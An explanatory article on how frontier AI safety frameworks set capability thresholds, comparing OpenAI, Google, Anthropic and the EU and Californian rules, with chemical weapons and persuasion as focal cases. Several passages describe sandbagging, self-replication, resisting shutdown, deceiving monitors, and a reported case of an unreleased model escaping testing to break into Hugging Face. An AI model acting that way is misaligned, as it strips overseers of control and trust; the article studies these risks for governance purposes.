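# Capability Thresholds for Hazard Domains in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, with Chemistry and Persuasion as the Hard Cases

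## What a capability threshold is and what it triggers

A frontier AI safety framework is a document that sets out how an AI developer will look for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced ("frontier") models and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks deal with harm on a very large scale, while other company policies cover most everyday failings of AI, such as biased or false answers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

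Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has committed to examine the model more closely or protect it better. One threshold might be, roughly, that the model can help a beginner make a known chemical weapon. If tests show that a model has reached that level, the developer must put certain protections in place before release. Otherwise, it can release the model without them.

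### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became the research organisation METR. Anthropic explained the need for it by comparing AI models to cars. If each new car model had some chance of developing a dangerous ability, such as accelerating to supersonic speed, the manufacturer would want to test every new model and have a plan for what to do if a test found such an ability.

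Anthropic (2023) published the first such plan, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, on 19 September 2023. The policy loosely followed US biosafety levels, the graded rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Each "AI safety level" described what a model could do and set out the security and release measures it would need. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. It defined level 3 in advance and promised to write the tests for level 4 before training any level 3 model. The first version of the policy also committed Anthropic to pause training or delay release whenever its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to protect them.

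OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each model received two grades, one before protective measures and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if the second grade was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or lower. Google DeepMind published its version on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches those levels.

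Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind if they had not already done so. Under the terms in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each framework would state when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. At the same summit, the UK government announced a looser promise by 27 nations to work together on shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk of a model helping to build biological or chemical weapons. The December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published policies, nine of which have capability thresholds.

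These documents change often, so any statement about them needs a date. Anthropic (2026) had reached version 3.0 of its policy by 24 February 2026. Google DeepMind (2025) revised its CCL definitions in September 2025, and in April 2026 added a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

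### One model, from test to release

The frameworks share an if-then structure. If a model has a specified capability, then the developer must take specified measures. The example below takes an imaginary model through the steps in OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which lays them out more explicitly than most. The scores and the group's decisions are invented.

Before the model exists, the developer chooses a hazard domain, a class of severe harm that it treats as one unit, in this case chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI applies five criteria to that choice, including severity and whether the capability is measurable. The developer also writes a threat model for the domain, which describes who might cause the harm, by what steps, and where an AI model would help. One threat model might describe a small group with some university science training and no state backing that tries to make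 a known agent and turns to the model whenever the group meets a technical problem it can't solve.

The threshold follows from the threat model. A model reaches the level OpenAI calls High if it gives a "novice" (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Such help is usually called uplift, meaning the increase in a person's chance of success from using the model, measured against a stated baseline. For example, if 10 of 100 beginners complete a harmless practice task in a laboratory with only a search engine, and 25 of 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

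Once the model is trained, the developer starts testing it. A determined attacker would try to get as much out of the model as possible, so the developer tests a variant that almost never refuses on safety grounds, instead of the version customers will use, and runs it at the highest settings with the best supporting software available. Automated tests come first. For each test, the developer has already set a score that signals the model may have reached the threshold. Suppose that score is 70% on a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting, and the model gets 78%.

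That result goes into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, or tests by outside organisations. Here the group asks for the deep dive, the experts confirm that beginners get real help, and the group decides that the model has reached High. Its decision is a judgment based on all the evidence, including how good the tests were.

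The "then" half now requires the developer to put safeguards in place to limit harmful use of the capability. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring use, limiting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy). Staff list the ways the planned release could lead to the harm, match each to a safeguard, and decide how to measure whether the safeguard works and how well it has to work. A Safeguards Report records their findings and an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If refusals stop nearly all dangerous requests and monitoring catches most of the rest, the residual risk comes from the few users who get past both.

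The same group reads this second report. In the imaginary case, it finds the refusals too easy to get round for a public launch and recommends opening the model only to vetted research laboratories while the engineers improve the monitoring. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. Two months later, the developer presents new test results, and the group recommends general release. The model's capabilities do not change during this process. OpenAI writes in its change log that reducing risk does not usually require reducing capability.

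The level above High is called Critical and covers capabilities that create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI's duty begins earlier at this level, because it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. Its 2025 text says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level.

A real model has since tested that clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in a coming model, Astra. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding. OpenAI now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could discover unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how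 to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Constantin (2026) had reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The 2025 text had expected an update before any model reached the Critical level, but OpenAI was still rewriting its rules when the first candidate arrived. The "if" condition was therefore in play before the "then" response was settled. Anthropic had foreseen this kind of trouble in 2023, when it compared its own policy to building an aeroplane in flight.

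### Two thresholds, two questions

The imaginary model was subject to two decisions, and people use the word "threshold" for both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, separated them in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025). An *enabling capability threshold* marks abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. Google DeepMind's CCLs and OpenAI's High level are thresholds of this kind. An *acceptable development or deployment threshold* applies to a model that has already crossed the enabling one, and is used to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for release or further training.

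A model may be well over the enabling threshold and still be fit for release if its safeguards hold. It may also be fit for one kind of release and unfit for another. According to the Forum, Meta's framework grades a model in its proposed setting, which may be closed use, limited release or open weights. Open weights let anyone download the model and run it privately, where the developer can't monitor it. The enabling threshold therefore concerns the model alone, while the deployment threshold also concerns its safeguards, its users and, the Forum adds, how resilient society is to the harm.

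Capability thresholds in the strict sense are enabling thresholds, which developers tend to define in more detail than their criteria for deployment. For deployment, OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Neither phrase comes with a number, so the decision depends a good deal on the judgment of whoever makes it.

Part of that judgment concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools and other models already make possible. If a freely downloadable model already gives beginners the same 15 points of uplift, releasing another one adds little. Under OpenAI's framework, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, that it says publicly what it is doing, and that it stays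 more protective than the other company. The Frontier Model Forum calls the weakness of this reasoning "risk creep": a series of models can together add a lot of risk even though none adds enough to cross a threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this reasoning for its own models by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring added risk.

The reasons for splitting the decision in two are mostly practical. A developer can use an enabling threshold to decide when to start building safeguards. If it waited for proof of danger, it would start too late, and if it built every safeguard at once, it would spend heavily to guard against abilities its models may not have for years.

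### Why a threshold is a proxy for risk

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Aviation regulators can limit risk directly, for example by setting a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have long flight records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers lack both, so Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls capability "an indirect proxy for risk" and defends its use as a compromise. A limit on training compute is easier to check, but it misses small models with dangerous capabilities and catches large models without them. A limit on risk itself would be closest to what matters, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably.

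A rough formula, which none of these frameworks uses, shows how much a capability result leaves out:

added harm per year ≈ N × s × (p₁ − p₀) × H

Here N is the number of serious attempts in a year, p₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, p₁ the chance with its help, H the harm done by a success, and s the share of attempts in which the safeguards fail to block that help. An enabling threshold concerns the uplift, p₁ − p₀, and assumes no safeguards (s = 1). Suppose the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. With one attempt a year and no safeguards, the added harm is 0.02 × H. With fifty attempts, it is H, even though the model's test results are the same. Safeguards that fail one time in ten reduce the added harm from those fifty attempts to 0.1 × H. The deployment threshold has to account for the whole product, including N, which a capability test cannot measure.

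Tests also measure uplift only indirectly. For example, questions about laboratory troubleshooting serve as a proxy for the help an attacker would get over weeks of work. A high score can overstate the danger, since the model may be of little use to someone who cannot obtain materials or equipment. A model may also score below the threshold and become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to draw out its capabilities. For this reason, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on capability.

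Some proposals would use a proxy less directly related to the harm. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have called for common thresholds across the industry, with developers required to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is attractive because different companies could compare it. But a model's score could improve because it got better at almost any subject, so a developer would still need separate tests to find out whether the model had become more useful to someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

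## How developers choose which hazards get a threshold

A developer that tests its models one hazard at a time must first decide which hazards to test for. Each hazard adds work to every later release, because the developer has to maintain the threat model, run the tests and have safeguards ready in case a model crosses the threshold. If the developer leaves a hazard out, its usage policies may still forbid the harmful use, but no capability test for that hazard can delay a release.

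Analysts usually search for candidate hazards in two ways. In the process that the Frontier Model Forum describes, they may start with a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how a model could help cause it. They may also start with what models can do and ask what harm could follow. They then fill in the detail with forecasting studies, expert surveys and tabletop exercises (rehearsals of an imagined crisis). This search can turn up more hazards than a company could test for at every release, so the company needs a rule for choosing among them.

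### Five criteria and four features

OpenAI published its rule in April 2025, drawing partly on Meta's framework. A capability becomes a *Tracked Category* if the risk it creates meets five criteria, and OpenAI then measures that capability for every release the framework covers. Two months later the Forum listed four features of the risks for which it considers such frameworks especially valuable.

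| OpenAI's criterion | What OpenAI requires | Nearest feature on the Forum's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | It is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables severe harm | Credibility: a credible pathway to extreme harm exists, even if the harm is unlikely |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
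| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Severity and scale: severe harm to many people, or damage in the tens of billions of dollars |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, the actor in question could not cause the outcome at that scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021 | Heightened marginal risk: the model is more than an equally effective alternative to existing tools |
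| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists | Velocity and irreversibility: the impact could be instant or impossible to reverse |

The lists overlap a good deal, but a hazard can pass only one of them. A cyberattack that did $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would be large enough for the Forum's list but too small for OpenAI's. The Forum acknowledges that developers share no standard number. Its own figure is close to the one in Britain's National Risk Register, which it cites as a precedent. The Register counts an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds of damage. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

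Chemical weapons are more than a century old, but a chemical attack can still be "net new" because OpenAI's definition of the outcome includes who causes it and at what cost. An attack that only a state could mount in 2021 would count as new if a model enabled a small group to carry it out. The Forum gives nearly the same example for marginal risk. However, OpenAI's suggested baseline stays at 2021, so a hazard can still count as new even if last year's models already helped with it. The Forum compares a model with existing tools, so its baseline shifts as those tools improve.

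Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on the baseline year. OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement compares a model's help to OpenAI's researchers with what they had in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, points out in his long critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025) that with a 2021 baseline, the models of spring 2025 would already have been very close to the threshold.

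A harm does not have to be instantaneous to meet the last criterion. An epidemic takes weeks to spread, but it may be impossible to stop once it has begun. The Forum reasons that such harms come with too little warning for a developer to react, so the safeguards have to exist beforehand. Mowshowitz agrees that if people can repair a harm after it starts, that is a good reason to leave it out, but he objects that some harms could also take away people's will to repair them. He had persuasion in mind, which OpenAI removed from the framework in 2025, saying that its risks did not fit the criteria.

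Measurability is the only one of OpenAI's criteria with no counterpart on the Forum's list, and this affects how each organisation treats autonomy. The Forum counts advanced autonomous behaviour, along with CBRN threats and cyberattack, among the hazards on which developers are converging, even though it concedes that nobody has established methods for assessing such behaviour. OpenAI used to track model autonomy as a single category, but in 2025 it kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category and moved the rest to a list of subjects for research. The two lists may serve different purposes. The Forum's features describe the hazards that deserve this kind of policy, while OpenAI's criteria determine which hazards its staff must test for before each release, and staff can do that only where a test exists.

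The 17 April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes a process for choosing domains. Google's staff consider a wide range of risks, looking at what its models can do, what they tend to do, and what tools and access they have. They also use internal lists of risks, in-house expertise and outside research. They then judge which risks could be significant or severe. So far they have chosen four domains: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a joint domain for machine-learning research and misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions). For each domain, staff trace the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and derive the Critical Capability Levels from them.

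Google does not require a hazard to be measurable before giving it a threshold, and it says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. This lets it act on a hazard before good tests exist. But Google publishes no list of criteria that outsiders could use to argue that it has left out a hazard, as Mowshowitz does with OpenAI's five criteria.

### Why OpenAI tracks biology and not nuclear weapons

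OpenAI does not publish a criterion-by-criterion case for biological capability, but its threat model and thresholds contain most of the argument. In the pathway it describes, a novice non-state actor uses the model's help to create a known biological threat. For severity, OpenAI points to the level above, where a model could help an expert develop a new agent as dangerous as those in the top US category of biological threats, and estimates that this could cause millions of deaths. The novice's success would be net new if the same person could not have created the threat with the tools available in 2021. On remedies, OpenAI writes that such an agent would spread easily and that society has few safeguards against it.

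The remaining criterion is measurability. OpenAI has expert-written tests that cover every stage from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, including questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. It also tests whether a model can use relevant tools directly. Chemical weapons belong to the same Tracked Category as biological weapons, although OpenAI rates their potential severity lower.

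Biology meets the measurability criterion in the sense that OpenAI can test for abilities related to the harm, but the tests do not by themselves show when a model is dangerous enough to reach the High threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another commentary on the 2025 text, points out that this threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a threat, or all of them.

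OpenAI had tracked nuclear and radiological weapons as part of its CBRN category since 2023. In 2025 it made them a *Research Category*, its term for a hazard that could contribute to severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. Neither severity nor the criterion about speed and remedy can explain the change. OpenAI expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones and prioritizes them in its research for that reason, and a nuclear explosion is about as sudden and irreparable as a harm can be.

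OpenAI's stated reasons for the move are that basic facts about nuclear weapon design are public, but the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. A would-be builder also faces physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development "outside a classified context".

OpenAI doesn't say which of the five criteria nuclear capability fails, but the likeliest answer is measurability. OpenAI makes a capability a Research Category either because it needs more research and threat modelling before anyone can measure it rigorously, or because it does no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other hazards. The second reason clearly doesn't apply to nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with the new text,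 also describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations". The physical barriers could suggest that nuclear capability fails on plausibility instead, because advice from a model that can't supply fissile material may not bring anyone much closer to a bomb. But OpenAI uses the barriers to explain why the subject is hard to study, and does not say that they make the harm implausible.

Classification would get in the way of a test because the people writing it need to know which pieces of knowledge a weapon-builder is missing and what a correct answer looks like. If that information is secret, a company without access can test a model only on what is already public, and a high score there may be weak evidence that the model could supply the missing knowledge.

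Better tests would help only if the problem is measurement rather than plausibility. In that case, the remedy is to work with people who have clearance, and OpenAI says it will consult US national security officials on how to assess these risks. Its treatment of radiological weapons is harder to explain, because it calls their risks "related but distinct" but moves them along with nuclear risks without giving a separate reason.

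Even Mowshowitz accepts OpenAI's demotion of nuclear and radiological threats as a matter of priorities, because he regards biology as by far the largest of the four CBRN threats. He is surprised, though, that OpenAI and the government have not yet solved the problem of classified information. He also says that "nuclear is not the main issue" would have been an adequate argument for the change, but OpenAI did not make it. Google still keeps nuclear and radiological threats in the same domain as chemical and biological ones.

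### Hazards that nobody can measure well

OpenAI's research list includes four other capabilities besides nuclear and radiological weapons. *Long-range Autonomy* is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack. *Sandbagging* means performing differently in a test than in real use, typically by doing worse on purpose. *Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. *Undermining Safeguards* means acting against the measures meant to contain the model, for example by deceiving the people or systems that monitor it.

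One objection to the measurability criterion is that it selects for hazards that are easy to test, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Mowshowitz writes that if researchers need more work to quantify a risk, "that doesn't make the risk go away". He wants OpenAI to define High and Critical levels for the research list anyway and to judge models against them qualitatively until better tests are available. Under his proposal, OpenAI would have to treat a model as at least High if staff suspected it had reached either level.

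His proposal for autonomous replication, for example, starts from OpenAI's 2023 wording. A model would be Critical if it could survive and copy itself profitably in the wild with minimal human instruction and without an explicit list of methods, and High if it needed the list. The definition doesn't set a test score, but people who build tests could use it to decide what to measure. He also cites results from RepliBench, a replication benchmark that appeared the same week, as evidence that models were already close.

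In OpenAI's defense, its Research Categories exist for these hazards. OpenAI commits to developing threat models for them, investing in tests and sharing summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI gives a different reason for not setting thresholds for replication and long-range autonomy, saying their threat models are not yet mature enough. A new benchmark would not be enough in those two cases, because OpenAI would still need to work out which scores indicated which harm.

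Another argument for requiring a test is that a threshold is meant to help reviewers tell one model from another. Suppose OpenAI set a High level for undermining safeguards but had no test for it. Its Safety Advisory Group would have no results on this question when it reviewed a new model. The threshold would never have any effect if missing results counted as a pass. If they counted as a failure, every new model would need the full set of safeguards, including models far too weak to threaten them.

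This argument works against a threshold with no evidence behind it, but Mowshowitz is asking for judgment on incomplete evidence, which developers already rely on. OpenAI makes decisions on Tracked Categories by "holistic judgment", with test scores as one part. Its High level for self-improvement depends on whether a model is worth as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer, which no single benchmark could establish. Google lets expert opinion and other information count towards its alert thresholds alongside test results, and it may also look at its own recent progress to judge whether its models are speeding up AI research.

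OpenAI has acted on something close to Mowshowitz's rule. Constantin reported that it paused work on Astra while it still only suspected that the model had Critical cyber capability. But OpenAI had cyber tests that gave it reason for suspicion. Without any tests, the outcome would depend on who made the judgment, and Mowshowitz doesn't trust OpenAI's leadership to make it. To satisfy him, his rule would need an outside judge, or at least a published explanation of each judgment.

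OpenAI also commits to less for its Research Categories than for its Tracked Categories. It promises to measure the Tracked Categories for every covered release, but not the Research Categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the research list but says it is unclear whether or when OpenAI will measure the hazards on it, and notes that the promise to publish test results mentions only Tracked Categories. The framework gives a response to each research hazard, but labels these responses "potential". For example, if a model is sandbagging, testers should work around the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also sets no deadline for moving a hazard to the Tracked Categories or removing it from the list, so a hazard could stay there for as long as it remained difficult to measure.

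The objection seems right about definitions but only partly right about tests. OpenAI could easily define a High level of autonomous replication, and outsiders could then check whether new evidence met the definition. Using that definition to block a release would be harder, because the company would also have to say how much suspicion is enough to block one.

Some hazards can't be defined, even qualitatively, because nobody has thought of them yet. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a category for these "unknown unknowns", which the 2025 version dropped. Mowshowitz considers this a serious loss because OpenAI will now revise its framework only once a new danger becomes known, and he thinks the unknown should count as a threat in its own right. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal, arguing that the category never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it. A category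 without content can't have a test or a threshold, so it is hard to see what this one could have required in practice. The Forum suggests a more workable substitute: developers watch how people use released models, consult experts from fields outside the current list, and check whatever they find against the four features.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI rewrote its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. Constantin attributes the decision partly to Astra's cyber capability and partly to an incident during testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

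In the dispute over measurability, the break-in gives the objection some support, because a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company seems to show two of the abilities on the research list, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The support is weaker than it might appear, because cyber capability was already a Tracked Category. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 entry on cyber that a model combining such skills with long-range autonomy might get past the company's own containment and monitoring, and it had tests for part of that danger. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do, and a developer can make that mistake with a tracked hazard too.

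OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December 2026, and on 1 September it judged Astra against the existing Critical threshold. As far as the public record shows, the five criteria still apply, with three Tracked Categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and five Research Categories. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address legal requirements, also covers CBRN as a whole and harmful manipulation, because regulation shapes its list.

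OpenAI's practice has changed more than its published categories. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its staff test whether teams of its strongest models can reach the internet, escape their security boundaries and contact other agents they are supposed to be isolated from. They also measure "monitorability", how reliably a monitoring system can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

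These tests come close to measuring the ability to undermine safeguards, which OpenAI considered not ready for tracking in 2025. If the tests prove reliable, OpenAI will lose its main reason for keeping that capability on the research list and will have to either track it under the new framework or explain why not.

Altman and Brockman have proposed common industry thresholds based on general intelligence rather than on hazards. The thresholds would limit how far a model's general intelligence may exceed that of people, and the limit would rise as safeguards improve. The Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) that a developer would have to show it could monitor a model's behaviour well enough before passing the first threshold. This is a proposal to other companies, not a new version of the framework.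 Under this rule, a model could reach a threshold before anyone had named the harm it might do, which is close to what Mowshowitz wanted from the category for unknown unknowns.

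## Which frameworks cover chemistry and persuasion, and what the law requires

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers harmful manipulation. Between the two, the company committed to a European code that lists manipulation among the risks a developer must assess, and OpenAI can't remove hazards from that list.

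OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep two documents. One is voluntary and covers the hazards the company considers most serious. Anthropic's is the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other explains how the company complies with the law. Anthropic calls its version the Frontier Compliance Framework in its online Transparency Hub.

The table below covers both kinds and newer versions of other companies' policies, such as Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. "Shared" means chemical weapons fall under the same threshold as biological weapons, or as CBRN hazards in general. The entries for Microsoft, Amazon and xAI describe the versions that METR compared in December 2025, which may have changed since. The last entry, for a Chinese laboratory and a Beijing safety organisation, is based on the risk areas in the test report that accompanied their framework.

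| Developer and framework | Version | Chemical weapons | Persuasion or manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Shared with biological | None |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | December 2025, as described in July 2026 | Covered as part of CBRN | Covered, with tiers according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2, April 2025 | Shared with biological | None |
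| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Shared with biological | Named, but no level defined |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Shared across CBRN | Own Critical Capability Level |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, April 2026 | Shared with biological | Not among its three risk areas |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | Compared December 2025 | Shared across CBRN | None |
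| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | Compared December 2025 | Shared across CBRN | None |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Compared December 2025 | Covered as part of CBRN | None listed |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | First version, July 2025 | Shared with biological | Own risk area |

Every developer in the table covers chemical weapons, but none appears to give them a separate threshold. Coverage of persuasion is much less consistent. Google is the only American company in the table whose main framework sets a capability threshold for manipulation. Of the twelve policies METR compared, it lists only one besides Google's that names manipulation, from the chipmaker NVIDIA. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, but not in NVIDIA's.

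### The European list

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, gives them a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting, according to their statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The final *Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

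The safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". It names four risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code, says these four stand out because their effects could cascade, be out of proportion to their cause, or be hard to contain. It describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people do or believe, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or a few high-stakes decision-makers.

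A signatory may identify further risks, but METR's template always has it analyse these four and write a series of risk tiers for each. Measure 4.1 of the Code, which METR quotes, requires the tiers to describe model capabilities, be measurable, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Without that last rule, a signatory could write only tiers that its model had already passed, leaving no further level to watch for. The template also has the signatory describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models may reach the next tier.

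The developer then tests the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. In the template, the developer reports the results to the EU AI Office, and it gives outside evaluators access to versions of the model with minimal safeguards unless the model counts as at least as safe as an earlier one. For its most capable models, the developer repeats the full assessment at least every six months. It can skip this if, for example, the model has not changed or a stronger one will replace it within a month.

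OpenAI requires a risk to be measurable before tracking it, whereas the Code lists manipulation first and then requires signatories to define measurable tiers for it. A signatory without a good test therefore has to develop one or write tiers it can't apply. Even METR, which specialises in testing AI models, found such tiers hard to write. It warns that its August 2025 draft does not always explain how a developer would measure the sample tiers.

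Most of the companies in the table have accepted these duties. The Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed the safety chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. PPC Land (2025), a trade publication, reported that Meta had refused to sign the Code, citing legal uncertainties. Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks under the Act itself, but it did not promise to follow the Code's method or to write a tier for manipulation.

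### What California and New York count as catastrophic

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk but lets developers choose the thresholds.

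A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if it is foreseeable and material, and if a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
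- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list names chemical weapons, so a developer can't satisfy the law with a framework that omits them. But the law does not require a separate chemical threshold, and a shared CBRN tier is enough.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list manipulation. Suppose a political group uses a model to run thousands of false accounts for six months and changes the result of a national election. The case would clearly fit the European description of harmful manipulation, but it would fall outside California's definition because nobody dies, no property is lost, people direct the whole operation, and six months of posts is hard to call a single incident.

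Manipulation can still matter in California as a means to a harm the statute lists. The statute counts theft by false pretence as theft, so an unsupervised model that tricked bank staff into transferring $1.2 billion would probably qualify. A model that talked an engineer into giving it access it should not have might also qualify, if it then escaped its developer's control and caused enough damage. But in both cases the developer could comply by setting thresholds for autonomous crime or loss of control, without measuring how persuasive the model was.

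The difference comes from what each jurisdiction set out to prevent. The European concept of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, even if no one is killed or injured. California's law covers a harm only if it causes deaths, injuries or financial loss on a large enough scale.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to California's approach. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 applied to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model that acted without meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The second condition covered a wider range of crimes than California's, so it might have included some large frauds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators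 on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither version lists manipulation as a separate harm, so an influence campaign run by people would again not be covered.

When Anthropic announced version 3 of its policy, it named the RAISE Act, SB 53 and the EU Code as rules that require developers to publish frameworks. Of the three, only the EU Code gives developers a reason to write a tier for manipulation.

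### Two frameworks at the same company

Two subsidiaries are responsible for compliance under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in Europe. The framework covers harms including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

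OpenAI counts only deaths in this figure, while California also counts serious injuries. The difference could matter for chemical weapons, because an attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 100 would be large enough for the statute but would not reach 50 deaths. OpenAI says its definition "includes" incidents above its figure, so the definition may also cover smaller ones, but OpenAI does not give a lower limit.

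The four risk categories are the same as in the EU Code. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, with examples of what a model at each tier could do. It does not describe any tier for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says it is still at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk. It estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three categories.

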